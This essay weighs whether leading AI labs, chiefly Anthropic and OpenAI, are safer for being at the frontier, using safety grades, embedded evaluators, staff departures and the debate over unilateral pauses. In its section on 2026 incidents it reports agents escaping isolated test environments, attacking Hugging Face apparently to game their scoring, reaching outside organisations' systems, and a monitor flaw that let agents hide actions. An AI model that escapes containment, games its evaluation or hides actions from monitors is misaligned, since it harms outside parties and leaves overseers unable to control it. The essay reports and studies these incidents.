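Anthropic's draft bill supports the charge better than the essays do. Politico reported on it in October, before the full text leaked. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents, possibly including parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had supported.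 After the criticism, the company promised to revise the language on state law. Amodei's essay in November was much stricter than the draft. Either the criticism changed Anthropic's position or the company asks for less in private than in public, and the text of its next bill should show which.

A rule can also be good for both an incumbent and everyone else. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", because both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The bootleggers profited from these laws, but that did not make the Baptists insincere. It's better to judge a safety rule by whether it reduces the danger, and whether a cheaper rule would work as well, than by its supporters' motives. Motives matter more when the company is the only source of information about how dangerous the technology is.

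### How these acts fare on the five questions

Anthropic came closest to courage when it refused the Defense Department. Most people would consider its aim worthy, the sacrifice was large and public, and the company has held its position through a presidential order and a defeat in court. It also risked mainly its own business. The government would answer that national security was at stake too, and that deserves some weight, though the district court thought the government was punishing the company for its opinions.

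Holding Mythos back does nearly as well, because Anthropic feared a specific danger and used the time to reduce it. The biology filters are sound practice and show what Aristotle would call fear of the right things. But all these acts concern dangers that Anthropic helped create by building the models, and they can't show that building them was right.

OpenAI's training pauses are better described as avoiding rashness than as showing courage, since it would have been reckless to carry on as before with agents that had just escaped their limits. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may deserve more credit. OpenAI gave up a planned product while its main rival was ahead, and if the reported reason is right, it did so because of its test results rather than another attack.

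Anthropic fails on the question of steadiness because it withdrew its promise to pause. Like Aristotle's rash man, it was bolder beforehand, promising a kind of restraint in 2023 that it gave up as the danger came closer. Part of the rashness was making the promise, since a company with investors and close rivals could not be confident of keeping it. Still, changing the text openly was better than quietly ignoring it. OpenAI does no better, because it has never had to keep the boldest promise in its Charter and has left itself free to decide that it never will have to.

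The most serious candidate for rashness is the plan to have AI build its successors while committing hundreds of billions of dollars to the effort. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. He has also written that with the right choices the risks can be made "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how Amodei would notice that he was wrong. That seems right, and the problem is worse because Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its ability to check its own models may decline. The third question is whether confidence rests on evidence, and Anthropic's confidence goes beyond its evidence unless it can say what result would show that its methods had failed. The same objection applies to OpenAI, which called it "imperative"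 to build smarter AI in the same post in which it asked for limits.

It is too early to draw a verdict from the six-week delay. The delay was voluntary and in the right direction, but it was too short and too private to test anyone's character. January will be more informative, because Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment work is good enough while its rivals are training their next models.

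## Whether the careful labs are safer and whether rivals follow

A company can make real sacrifices for safety and still be no safer than its rivals. The claim that careful labs are safer is a comparison, so testing it requires evidence gathered in the same way about several companies, and there is surprisingly little of that.

### The grades

The best-known comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), grades nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores behind these grades as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 respectively. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all received failing grades.

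A panel of academics and governance experts assigns the grades. Fortune reported that for the December 2025 edition the panel used public material and survey answers, and that only five of the eight companies then covered had answered the survey. A company that publishes a lot therefore has an advantage over one that takes the same precautions without publicizing them. eWeek also warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs, because they combine testing with governance and transparency. Whether a careful company does good or harm by joining the race depends partly on its own risk of causing a disaster, which no one could calculate from a C+.

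The ranking is still useful for comparing Anthropic with the companies that might replace it. Anthropic leads OpenAI by about a third of a letter grade. If Anthropic stopped and its customers and researchers moved to OpenAI or Google, little would change on this measure. Anthropic's lead over xAI and DeepSeek is much wider, so the claim that it is the safer developer is stronger against them, but they are probably not the companies that would take its place at the frontier.

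Anthropic doesn't lead on everything either. The reviewers put OpenAI first on risk assessment because it runs a wider range of tests and works with more varied outside testers. In December 2025 every company got a D or an F for "existential safety", which covers the danger that the better-us-than-them argument is about. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune that the reviewers found this "kind of jarring" in companies explicitly chasing superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

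### When models reached real systems

Unlike published policies, the incidents of 2026 are evidence of how labs behave. In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exploited a software vulnerability to escape the environments meant to isolate them, as NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) describes. METR's August report found that about 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test was scored.

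Anthropic's Claude models also reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that the company had meant to seal off, and then entered the systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three organisations were affected, that the faulty tests dated back to April, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

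OpenAI's incident was larger and more alarming, because the agents shared information and took on different roles. Anthropic at first told Congress that misconfigured tests best explained its own incidents. That explanation would clear the models of bad intentions, but it would do little to support the claim that frontier AI is safer in careful labs' hands, because a careful lab is supposed to be good at setting up dangerous tests.

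Counting incidents is a poor way to rank companies, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more of them, and one that runs more agents will have more to find. A short list of known incidents at Google or Meta would be reassuring only if those companies had looked as hard and disclosed as readily. A fair comparison would need a rate, such as escapes per million hours of agent work, counted the same way at every company.

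Anthropic has published some of the data needed to judge whether careful labs are safer. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. Company reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week. In one week in July, safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, a figure it calls conservative. Anthropic admits that no standard method exists but suggests that other labs publish the same measurements. Until they do, nobody can say whether 6% is high or low for the industry.

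Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company between 21 July and 11 August. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed the holes in its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. The finding doesn't show that Anthropic's monitor is better, because Anthropic's statistics are its own counts, and outsiders who attack a system will find things that a company's own counts leave out.

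### What METR could check

METR has also examined Anthropic's August risk report. Its first review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz's summary was that they questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

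For the second review METR saw much more, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The two sides disagree about whether the threshold was crossed, and the experiments on self-serving belief suggest that a company should not make that sort of judgement alone.

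The third and largest study produced METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times that of a year before, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that much of the speed-up came from models Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Staff with access to the most capable of them rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-ratings are unreliable, but the unreleased models matter when comparing labs, because an index that relies on public material can hardly cover systems the public doesn't know about.

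Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* can't check most of its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding that information could avoid speeding up a race, but it would also help a company that is ahead keep its lead. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It has not studied OpenAI, Google and Meta in the same way, so its work provides some evidence about whether Anthropic describes itself accurately but little about whether Anthropic is safer than they are.

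On this evidence, Anthropic has somewhat better published practices than its nearest rivals, but nobody has shown that its models are less likely to cause a disaster. This only weakly supports the claim that frontier AI is safer in Anthropic's hands.

### What rivals copied

The influence claim can hold even if Anthropic isn't much safer than its rivals, as long as it makes them safer than they would have been. Amodei says good practices spread through recruits who tell other companies why they turned them down, and sometimes through customers and journalists. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Mowshowitz likes the idea of using recruits this way but objects that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care. Amodei also doesn't say which practices spread this way or to whom, referring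 only to a "practice X". Anthropic could make his account much easier to believe by publishing a few dated examples.

Without those, one has to look at the order of events and at what else was pushing.

| Practice | Anthropic | Rivals | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy tying precautions to dangerous abilities | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta, February 2025 | Government summits from November 2023, later a California law |
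| Clause allowing weaker safeguards if a rival has none | October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Competition |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Promised 12 September 2026, began in October | OpenAI promised the same day, signed narrower agreements in November | Hugging Face attack, federal inquiry, White House accord |
| Refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control | In force by 2026 | None, according to Amodei | Lost sales |

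The safety policies are the best evidence that a careful lab can influence its rivals. Three large rivals adopted policies with much the same structure within eighteen months of Anthropic's. But the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks at a summit in Seoul the following May. Anthropic had also credited ARC Evals, the group that became METR, with ideas behind its policy. Anthropic probably influenced the form of its rivals' policies and led some companies to adopt them sooner, while governments did more to make them common across the industry.

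A defender who counts coming first as influence when it favors Anthropic has to count it for the second row too, even though each company might have written its clause about less careful rivals anyway, since they all faced the same commercial pressure.

The refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, one of the sacrifices on Amodei's list, is awkward for him because rivals apparently have not followed. He told Calvin that Anthropic was the first and, as far as he knew, "still only" frontier company to do this. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI has stopped supporting limits on chip exports, while Anthropic still supports them. Rivals seem more willing to copy a document than to give up revenue, as one would expect if reputation motivates them.

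Something similar happened with Amodei's calls to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the September essay, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. But OpenAI had first paused training in August, before the essay, after an incident of its own. Altman and Brockman's statement about limiting superintelligence appeared a few hours after Amodei announced his six-week delay in November (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026), so they must have been considering it already. Rivals may have been moving the same way for their own reasons, with Anthropic affecting the timing.

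OpenAI's lead on risk assessment could be a success for Anthropic's strategy, since a race to the top should end with rivals catching up. But the more Anthropic improves its rivals, the weaker the claim that AI is safer in its hands. Defenders can happily accept this, because raising safety standards across the industry is worth more than being the best company in it. They then have less reason, however, to say that Anthropic has to get there first.

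### The promise to evaluators

Embedded evaluators are the clearest recent test, because two companies made nearly the same promise on the same day and what they did next is public. Amodei pledged "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team whose role would include verifying that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and reporting incidents (Karpf quotes the pledge in full). Altman said OpenAI would match it. Two and a half weeks later, leaders of the main American labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

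Anthropic's version is fairly close to the pledge. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. These terms are better than the ones Anthropic started with. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

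Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be independent and should not hold equity in the company they examine. But Accenture, the consulting firm, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against embedding any firm at a lab where it has other significant business. Their objection is reasonable regardless of what Accenture's staff find.

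OpenAI's version is much further from the pledge. On 16 November it signed agreements with four respected groups, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will put six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

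Mowshowitz is glad of all this, but he finds that the evaluators can't see Slack, where staff discuss their work, and are limited in whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though such checks were the main purpose of the idea. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" after watching auditors haggle over small improvements in access.

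Amodei's essay almost certainly explains why Altman used those words on 12 September, but the agreements owe more, by OpenAI's own account, to the White House accord. OpenAI presented them as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. It had also let METR and Redwood in for a short pilot in July, before the essay.

Karpf doubts that the idea can work without a law. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, and Karpf answers that banks put up with them because the government requires it. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, he expects many to apply for jobs at the lab. He thinks the closest parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. The comparison is too harsh on METR, which published a disagreement with Anthropic about its threshold. Some of the nonprofits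 in talks with the company would also use their own money. But Karpf is right that Anthropic can withdraw the access whenever it likes. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, made the case for outside checks in September, when he told NPR that "we don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying". He also said the company had slowed down several times, but didn't say when or what it had slowed.

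### One safer lab after another

Whatever good this influence does has to be weighed against the speed that each new lab adds. Altman proposed OpenAI so that someone other than Google would build advanced AI first. Six years later, a group left OpenAI to found Anthropic because, as the founders told Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, they wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, Futurism suggested that it might be heading down the same path as its rivals. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but Anthropic's founders were themselves saying that OpenAI had not worked out as the safer lab.

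The evidence that OpenAI's entry sped up the race is strong. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within weeks The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot the following February. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models use, in 2017 and already had its own large language models, so OpenAI may have sped up release more than discovery. Still, public demand brought in money, which has driven much of what came later.

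The evidence on Anthropic is more mixed. Its founders worked on scaling at OpenAI partly because they wanted language models good enough to learn human values from people's feedback, so a safety motive helped to produce the larger models. METR's list of Anthropic's models includes an unreleased one from 2022, which fits the company's account of holding back its first Claude. By 2024 the company no longer showed this restraint. TIME's *Anthropic's CEO on Being an Underdog, AI Safety, and Economic Inequality* (2024) called the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic said beat OpenAI's newest model, a "broadside" in a race that Amodei had worried could end badly. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* puts the company's first funding round, in 2021, at $124 million, a small fraction of what it raised in 2026.

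One reply is that Anthropic would have existed in much the same form whatever its early backers did. Jaan Tallinn, one of those backers, says so in the discussion of a critical forum post, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*. He thinks the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, and turned to investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He may well be right that his money made little difference, but the company itself may still have made one. The same reply, given by each investor, recruit and supplier in turn, would also excuse all of them.

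Amodei's reply in 2024 was closer to fatalism. He told TIME that it might in some ways be good for the world if scaling stopped working, since "It would restrain everyone at the same time", but that whether it did was "mostly" a fact of nature. Whether bigger models work better is a fact of nature, but how quickly companies build them depends on how much they spend.

Tegmark blames the companies for stalling broad regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place", he told Axios in March for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). He called Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked most about safety. This is unfair in one respect, since Anthropic supported California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, but the company was already five years into the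 race when Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

OpenAI's founding very probably brought powerful AI closer. Anthropic's probably did too, though mostly from 2024 on and by an amount nobody has measured. If the benefit is a set of published policies that companies have since loosened, and the harm is a year less to prepare, the trade looks poor. It looks better if the harm is a month or two less to prepare, or if arrangements for embedded evaluators gain legal force.

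### Does it have to be first place?

Calvin attributes to Anthropic a remark made after the White House accord, "you can't do safety from second place," but does not say who made it or where it appeared. Amodei's considered position is less absolute. He thinks a race to the top also works when a lab is behind, only less powerfully.

The record supports the weaker position, and perhaps an even weaker one. Anthropic's most widely copied practice, the written safety policy, dates from September 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead. In mid-2024, TIME still described Anthropic as the youngest and smallest of the frontier labs, with less cash than its competitors. In the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was at or near the front, Altman matched its pledge within a day. That suggests Anthropic had more influence by then, but OpenAI was also answering for the attack on Hugging Face, and it then delivered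 less than Altman had promised.

A defender could say that Anthropic was never far enough behind to matter, since it was competing for the same recruits as OpenAI in 2023 and a lab two years behind would not have been. That seems right, but it is an argument for staying in contention, which is much cheaper and less dangerous than leading. Staying in contention is also roughly what Moskovitz and Branwen thought Anthropic originally meant to do.

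## People who joined, people who left, and the dispute over stopping alone

A lab needs people as well as computing power to stay competitive, and each of those people has had to decide whether the better-us-than-them argument is good enough to act on. Several have explained their decisions in public. Their accounts are not neutral, because people who join a lab and people who leave one both have a reason to believe they chose well. The accounts are most convincing when the writer admits something that makes the choice harder to defend.

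### Reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, made several such admissions. He had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds a good deal of AI safety research. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and its "constitution", the document that describes how Claude should behave. In the essay announcing the move, Carlsmith put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic might play an important part in that. He also thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

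Carlsmith could consistently think this and still take the job. Anthropic will make new versions of Claude with or without him, so he could ask whether his help would make Claude better. MacAskill reasoned the same way about replaceable workers, and the reasoning applies better to an employee who shapes a model's character than to the company's founders. But it leaves out how Carlsmith's choice affects other people. When a philosopher known for worrying about AI joins Anthropic, the company looks more trustworthy, and other worried people may follow him. Carlsmith said that he spoke only for himself, and that he had shown the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. The company employed him anyway, which is to its credit.

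Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. On 80,000 Hours' podcast later that year, he gave the work available as a major reason for his choice. He described dozens of well-defined safety projects and thought that people who wanted to help no longer had to work on theory or on persuading others to care. That is a good reason to work on safety, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should be at the frontier, since many of the same projects would be worth doing at Google DeepMind.

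Karnofsky is also less independent than most recruits. The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* quotes a Wired article noting that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. He sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, so Anthropic is the second safety-minded lab he has helped. He may understand better than any outsider how Anthropic makes decisions, but he would find it unusually hard to conclude that the company was a mistake.

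Both men joined before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, which also reports a New York Times writer's impression that there is little euphoria among them. She found them less concerned with money than with what people will do if AI takes all the jobs. Ivan Vendrov, a former employee, remembers the company differently. His *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026) describes "the fear-greed complex that paralyzed me at Anthropic three years ago", which he now sees everywhere in the San Francisco Bay Area. The title shows that he isn't hostile to the company. Both descriptions could be accurate, because someone who fears what AI will bring and also wants to be rich has two reasons to work there.

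Another former employee told The Washington Post that many colleagues believe they are building AI for the benefit of humanity, and therefore think it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power. This reasoning leaves out the comparison with rivals in the safer-hands claim. A company that believes it is simply good, rather than only better than its rivals, doesn't have to keep checking how much better it is and can treat any increase in its own power as progress.

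### Reasons for leaving

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on forecasting and governance, and left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. That June, The New York Times reported that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. He had been ready to give up shares worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his wealth, rather than sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat to his shares after the terms became public. By November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*, Kokotajlo's main scenario included an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors.

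In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, gives the fullest account of why a person might leave. He writes that he used to imagine himself as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He thinks many people like him would have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, and he hopes he would have left as Rotblat did. Because people in that position may be biased, misinformed or deceived, he did not trust himself to choose whichever action seemed to have the best results, so he looked for rules that would limit the damage if he was wrong.

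Some of the rules concern decisions that carry a chance of disaster. Some scientists on the bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated before the first test that it would not. Saunders thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably have been too high. Amodei's estimate that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity is at least a hundred times greater, though it covers everything AI might do rather than one test. Saunders would also want the benefits to be perhaps ten times as large as the downsides, to allow for errors in the calculation. He would want independent people to review the case too. He ranks the evidence a developer might offer from mathematical proof down to "vibes". He puts the common practice of finding a dangerous behaviour in a model and patching only that behaviour near the bottom. A developer who doesn't understand why the problem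 arose cannot know how many similar ones remain.

The other rules are about racing, which Saunders defines as doing something harmful on the grounds that it is better for the world if you win. He wants a racer to write down the conditions for stopping, keep checking how close the rivals are, and seriously try the alternatives. He adds that a rival just behind the leader may be there because it copies the leader, and so might not get much further alone, which defenders of the replacement claim tend to miss.

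Saunders says he tried to apply such rules while OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework. He noticed that the draft did not say whether the company would release a system it had rated "Critical", the level at which AI might cause millions of deaths. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether they might sometimes want to. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk, for which he gives it some credit. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days, Saunders no longer trusted the company's governance.

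He had planned to leave quietly, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who thought it worth staying. Then, like Kokotajlo, he received an agreement that threatened departing employees with losing millions of dollars in shares if they criticised the company. He points out that OpenAI could have dismissed a safety adviser who objected to a release, and then used the agreement to stop that person from telling the public or the government.

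Anthropic's terms were milder. In a statement in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, the company says nobody ever risked losing vested shares for criticising it. It admits that it routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. It had begun to remove these clauses and promised not to enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. According to Mowshowitz, he pledged in November to donate his equity. Anderson Cooper raised the warning in a television interview with Amodei and asked whether he believed that AI could kill everyone. Amodei replied that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately.

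Kokotajlo and Saunders left their employer because they stopped believing that it would act well when it mattered. Saunders thinks that leaving is usually safest once this trust is gone, because someone who can no longer see how decisions are made can't tell whether staying helps. The size of the danger doesn't explain who joined and who left. Carlsmith thought that the risk was in double digits and joined, while Kokotajlo thought that it was 70% and left. A pessimist could even have a stronger reason to take part, because a careful lab that cut a 70% risk by a tenth would do more good than one that cut a 20% risk by a tenth.

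Most employees who worry neither resign nor write long essays, but some have joined in a letter. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, two months before Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title. Employees give up less by joining such a letter than by resigning, and they remain in a position to object again. The letter may also have influenced Amodei, but OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public the same month, so it is hard to tell how much of his change of emphasis came from employees.

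### Alexander against stopping alone

Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. On 31 October 2026 he published "Against SURA", his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He uses the term for the demands that careful companies stop even if they expect the others to continue, that worried employees quit whatever their role, and that a worried country restrict AI even if its rivals do not.

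Alexander favours a pause that includes everyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (March 2026), he called it reasonable for protesters to ask each lab to promise to stop if all the others did, though he thought this very unlikely to happen. His second choice is for the most careful companies to agree on a pause among themselves. Under his fallback, which he calls Plan C, the careful companies build the largest lead they can and stop when AI is about to become too dangerous. They then use the lead to make it safe, and release it at "the last possible moment" before less careful companies overtake them.

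His main objection to SURA is that it would wreck the fallback if the wider pause fails. Careful companies would have stopped and worried employees would have resigned, leaving AI development to the people who worry least. Some evidence for this comes from OpenAI, where, according to Saunders, "many or all" of those who argued against releasing Critical systems have since left. However, Saunders and his colleagues had not been able to give the safety advisers a veto while they were there, and OpenAI gave up its threats against departing staff only after the story came out. People who had left achieved something that people inside could not, so resignations can improve a company's conduct even though they remove its objectors.

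Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%. In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, he said that a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90% chance of working. He got this figure by assuming that such a plan would carry a little less than half his usual risk. The figure is therefore not based on estimates of each step, such as the chance that a company could make a very powerful system safe in the time available. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect a lead of six to twelve months to be enough.

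### Would it be wrong anyway?

Mowshowitz wrote the most detailed reply. He begins from the obvious position that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop, and needs an extremely good reason not to. He calls building it "rather deontologically evil", meaning that the act itself is wrong whatever its results. He adds that a person might decide to do it anyway, but shouldn't pretend it is something else. This is close to Walzer's view of dirty hands, and somebody could accept it and still work at Anthropic.

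Mowshowitz also concedes Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause would be best but may well not happen, so the world should prepare for going without one. But he argues that even if the world should pursue both plans, it doesn't follow that each person must support both. He thinks a modest number of resignations and public warnings would probably help even the fallback plan. He is surely right that some division of labour is possible. Saunders can campaign while Carlsmith works on Claude, and each can respect the other's choice.

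Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the kind of rule Alexander is following. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he cites Alexander's own earlier argument that people should prefer "asymmetric weapons", such as honest debate, which work better for people who are right. Violence, by contrast, works equally well for everyone. Buterin thinks racing is like violence in this respect, because any company can say that it is the good one and must therefore get ahead. He admits that Plan C is more thoughtful than crude nationalism, but thinks the two are the same in practice.

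Alexander replies that he has always put a mutual agreement first, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reprints part of his reply. "Offer to stop, and race only if the others refuse" is a good rule because if every company followed it they would all stop, whereas "race if you think you are the good guys" is a terrible rule for everyone to follow. So Buterin's objection succeeds against a careful company that has not offered to stop, or has made the offer too vaguely for anyone to accept.

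### A pause with an end date

Geoffrey Irving, who has done safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander argued against a version of the unilateral pause that is easy to criticize. His *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a limited alternative. One frontier lab announces that it has stopped its research on making models more capable, or at least its large training runs. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and invites others to help improve the definition. Its researchers move to alignment and to products. If the other companies don't follow, it starts training again.

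This answers much of "Against SURA". The company keeps its safety staff and stays at the frontier, and its lead shrinks only by the length of the trial. Saunders had similarly proposed that a lab wanting to leave a race could improve its products without making its models more generally intelligent.

Irving also questions whether a company would find it easier to promise "we will stop if you do" than simply to stop. To keep the conditional promise, it would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the others had really stopped, and he doubts that companies act on such evidence. Fudenberg and Koh's models give some support to both sides, because whether rivals stop together depends on how quickly each can see what the other has done. A company that stops first at least takes a step its rivals can see.

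Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, rejects unilateral pauses for a more practical reason. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that precautions such as closer monitoring and delayed releases cost money, and only companies with a lead can afford them. If the leaders stopped, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The race models agree that a narrower lead leaves less room for caution. But Decker also thinks that AI has no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. If so, there is time for a short trial of Irving's kind now, while a mistake about how rivals would respond is still fairly cheap. (His post carries an advertisement for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, though he says that his views are independent of his sponsor.)

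Others think there is much less time. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "material risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Anyone who agrees with Christiano would find little use in a plan that starts with years of building up a lead. Mowshowitz thinks people revised their forecasts too far after METR's report on Anthropic, and warns readers to be ready for a fairly normal 2029 as well.

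### Whether there will be a lead to spend

The LessWrong user CA23 (2026) applied this question to Anthropic on 29 November, in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*. CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it is racing towards the most capable AI it thinks it can control. CA23 expects it to then pause and devote its lead to alignment research, and afterwards use much more powerful AI for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else.

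CA23 concedes that the strategy is one of the few fully worked-out plans for lasting safety, and that it might be the best one if the risk of AI turning against people were negligible. It also grants that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and that the company has probably made some competitors safer. But it expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead when the time comes to pause. The day after CA23 appeared, Anthropic announced its six-week delay. If CA23 is right about the final stage, that delay is longer than the entire lead the company could expect to have then.

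The length of the lead depends on the rival. Anthropic estimates that it is six to twelve months ahead of the large Chinese developers, according to the Romanian news report *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), but its American rivals are much closer. If the American companies paused together, they could spend most of a year on safety before the Chinese caught up, whereas Anthropic might have only a few weeks before OpenAI overtook it if it paused alone. So Alexander's fallback and CA23's criticism are less opposed than they look. The fallback has a chance only if the careful American companies can agree among themselves, and a company that wants it to work should be seeking that agreement now.

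### The duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares (2026), who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that he isn't sure whether it is moral to build something so dangerous because you could do it more safely than others. He doesn't say that Anthropic should simply shut down, but he is sure that anyone who takes on the task also takes on "an even greater responsibility" to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

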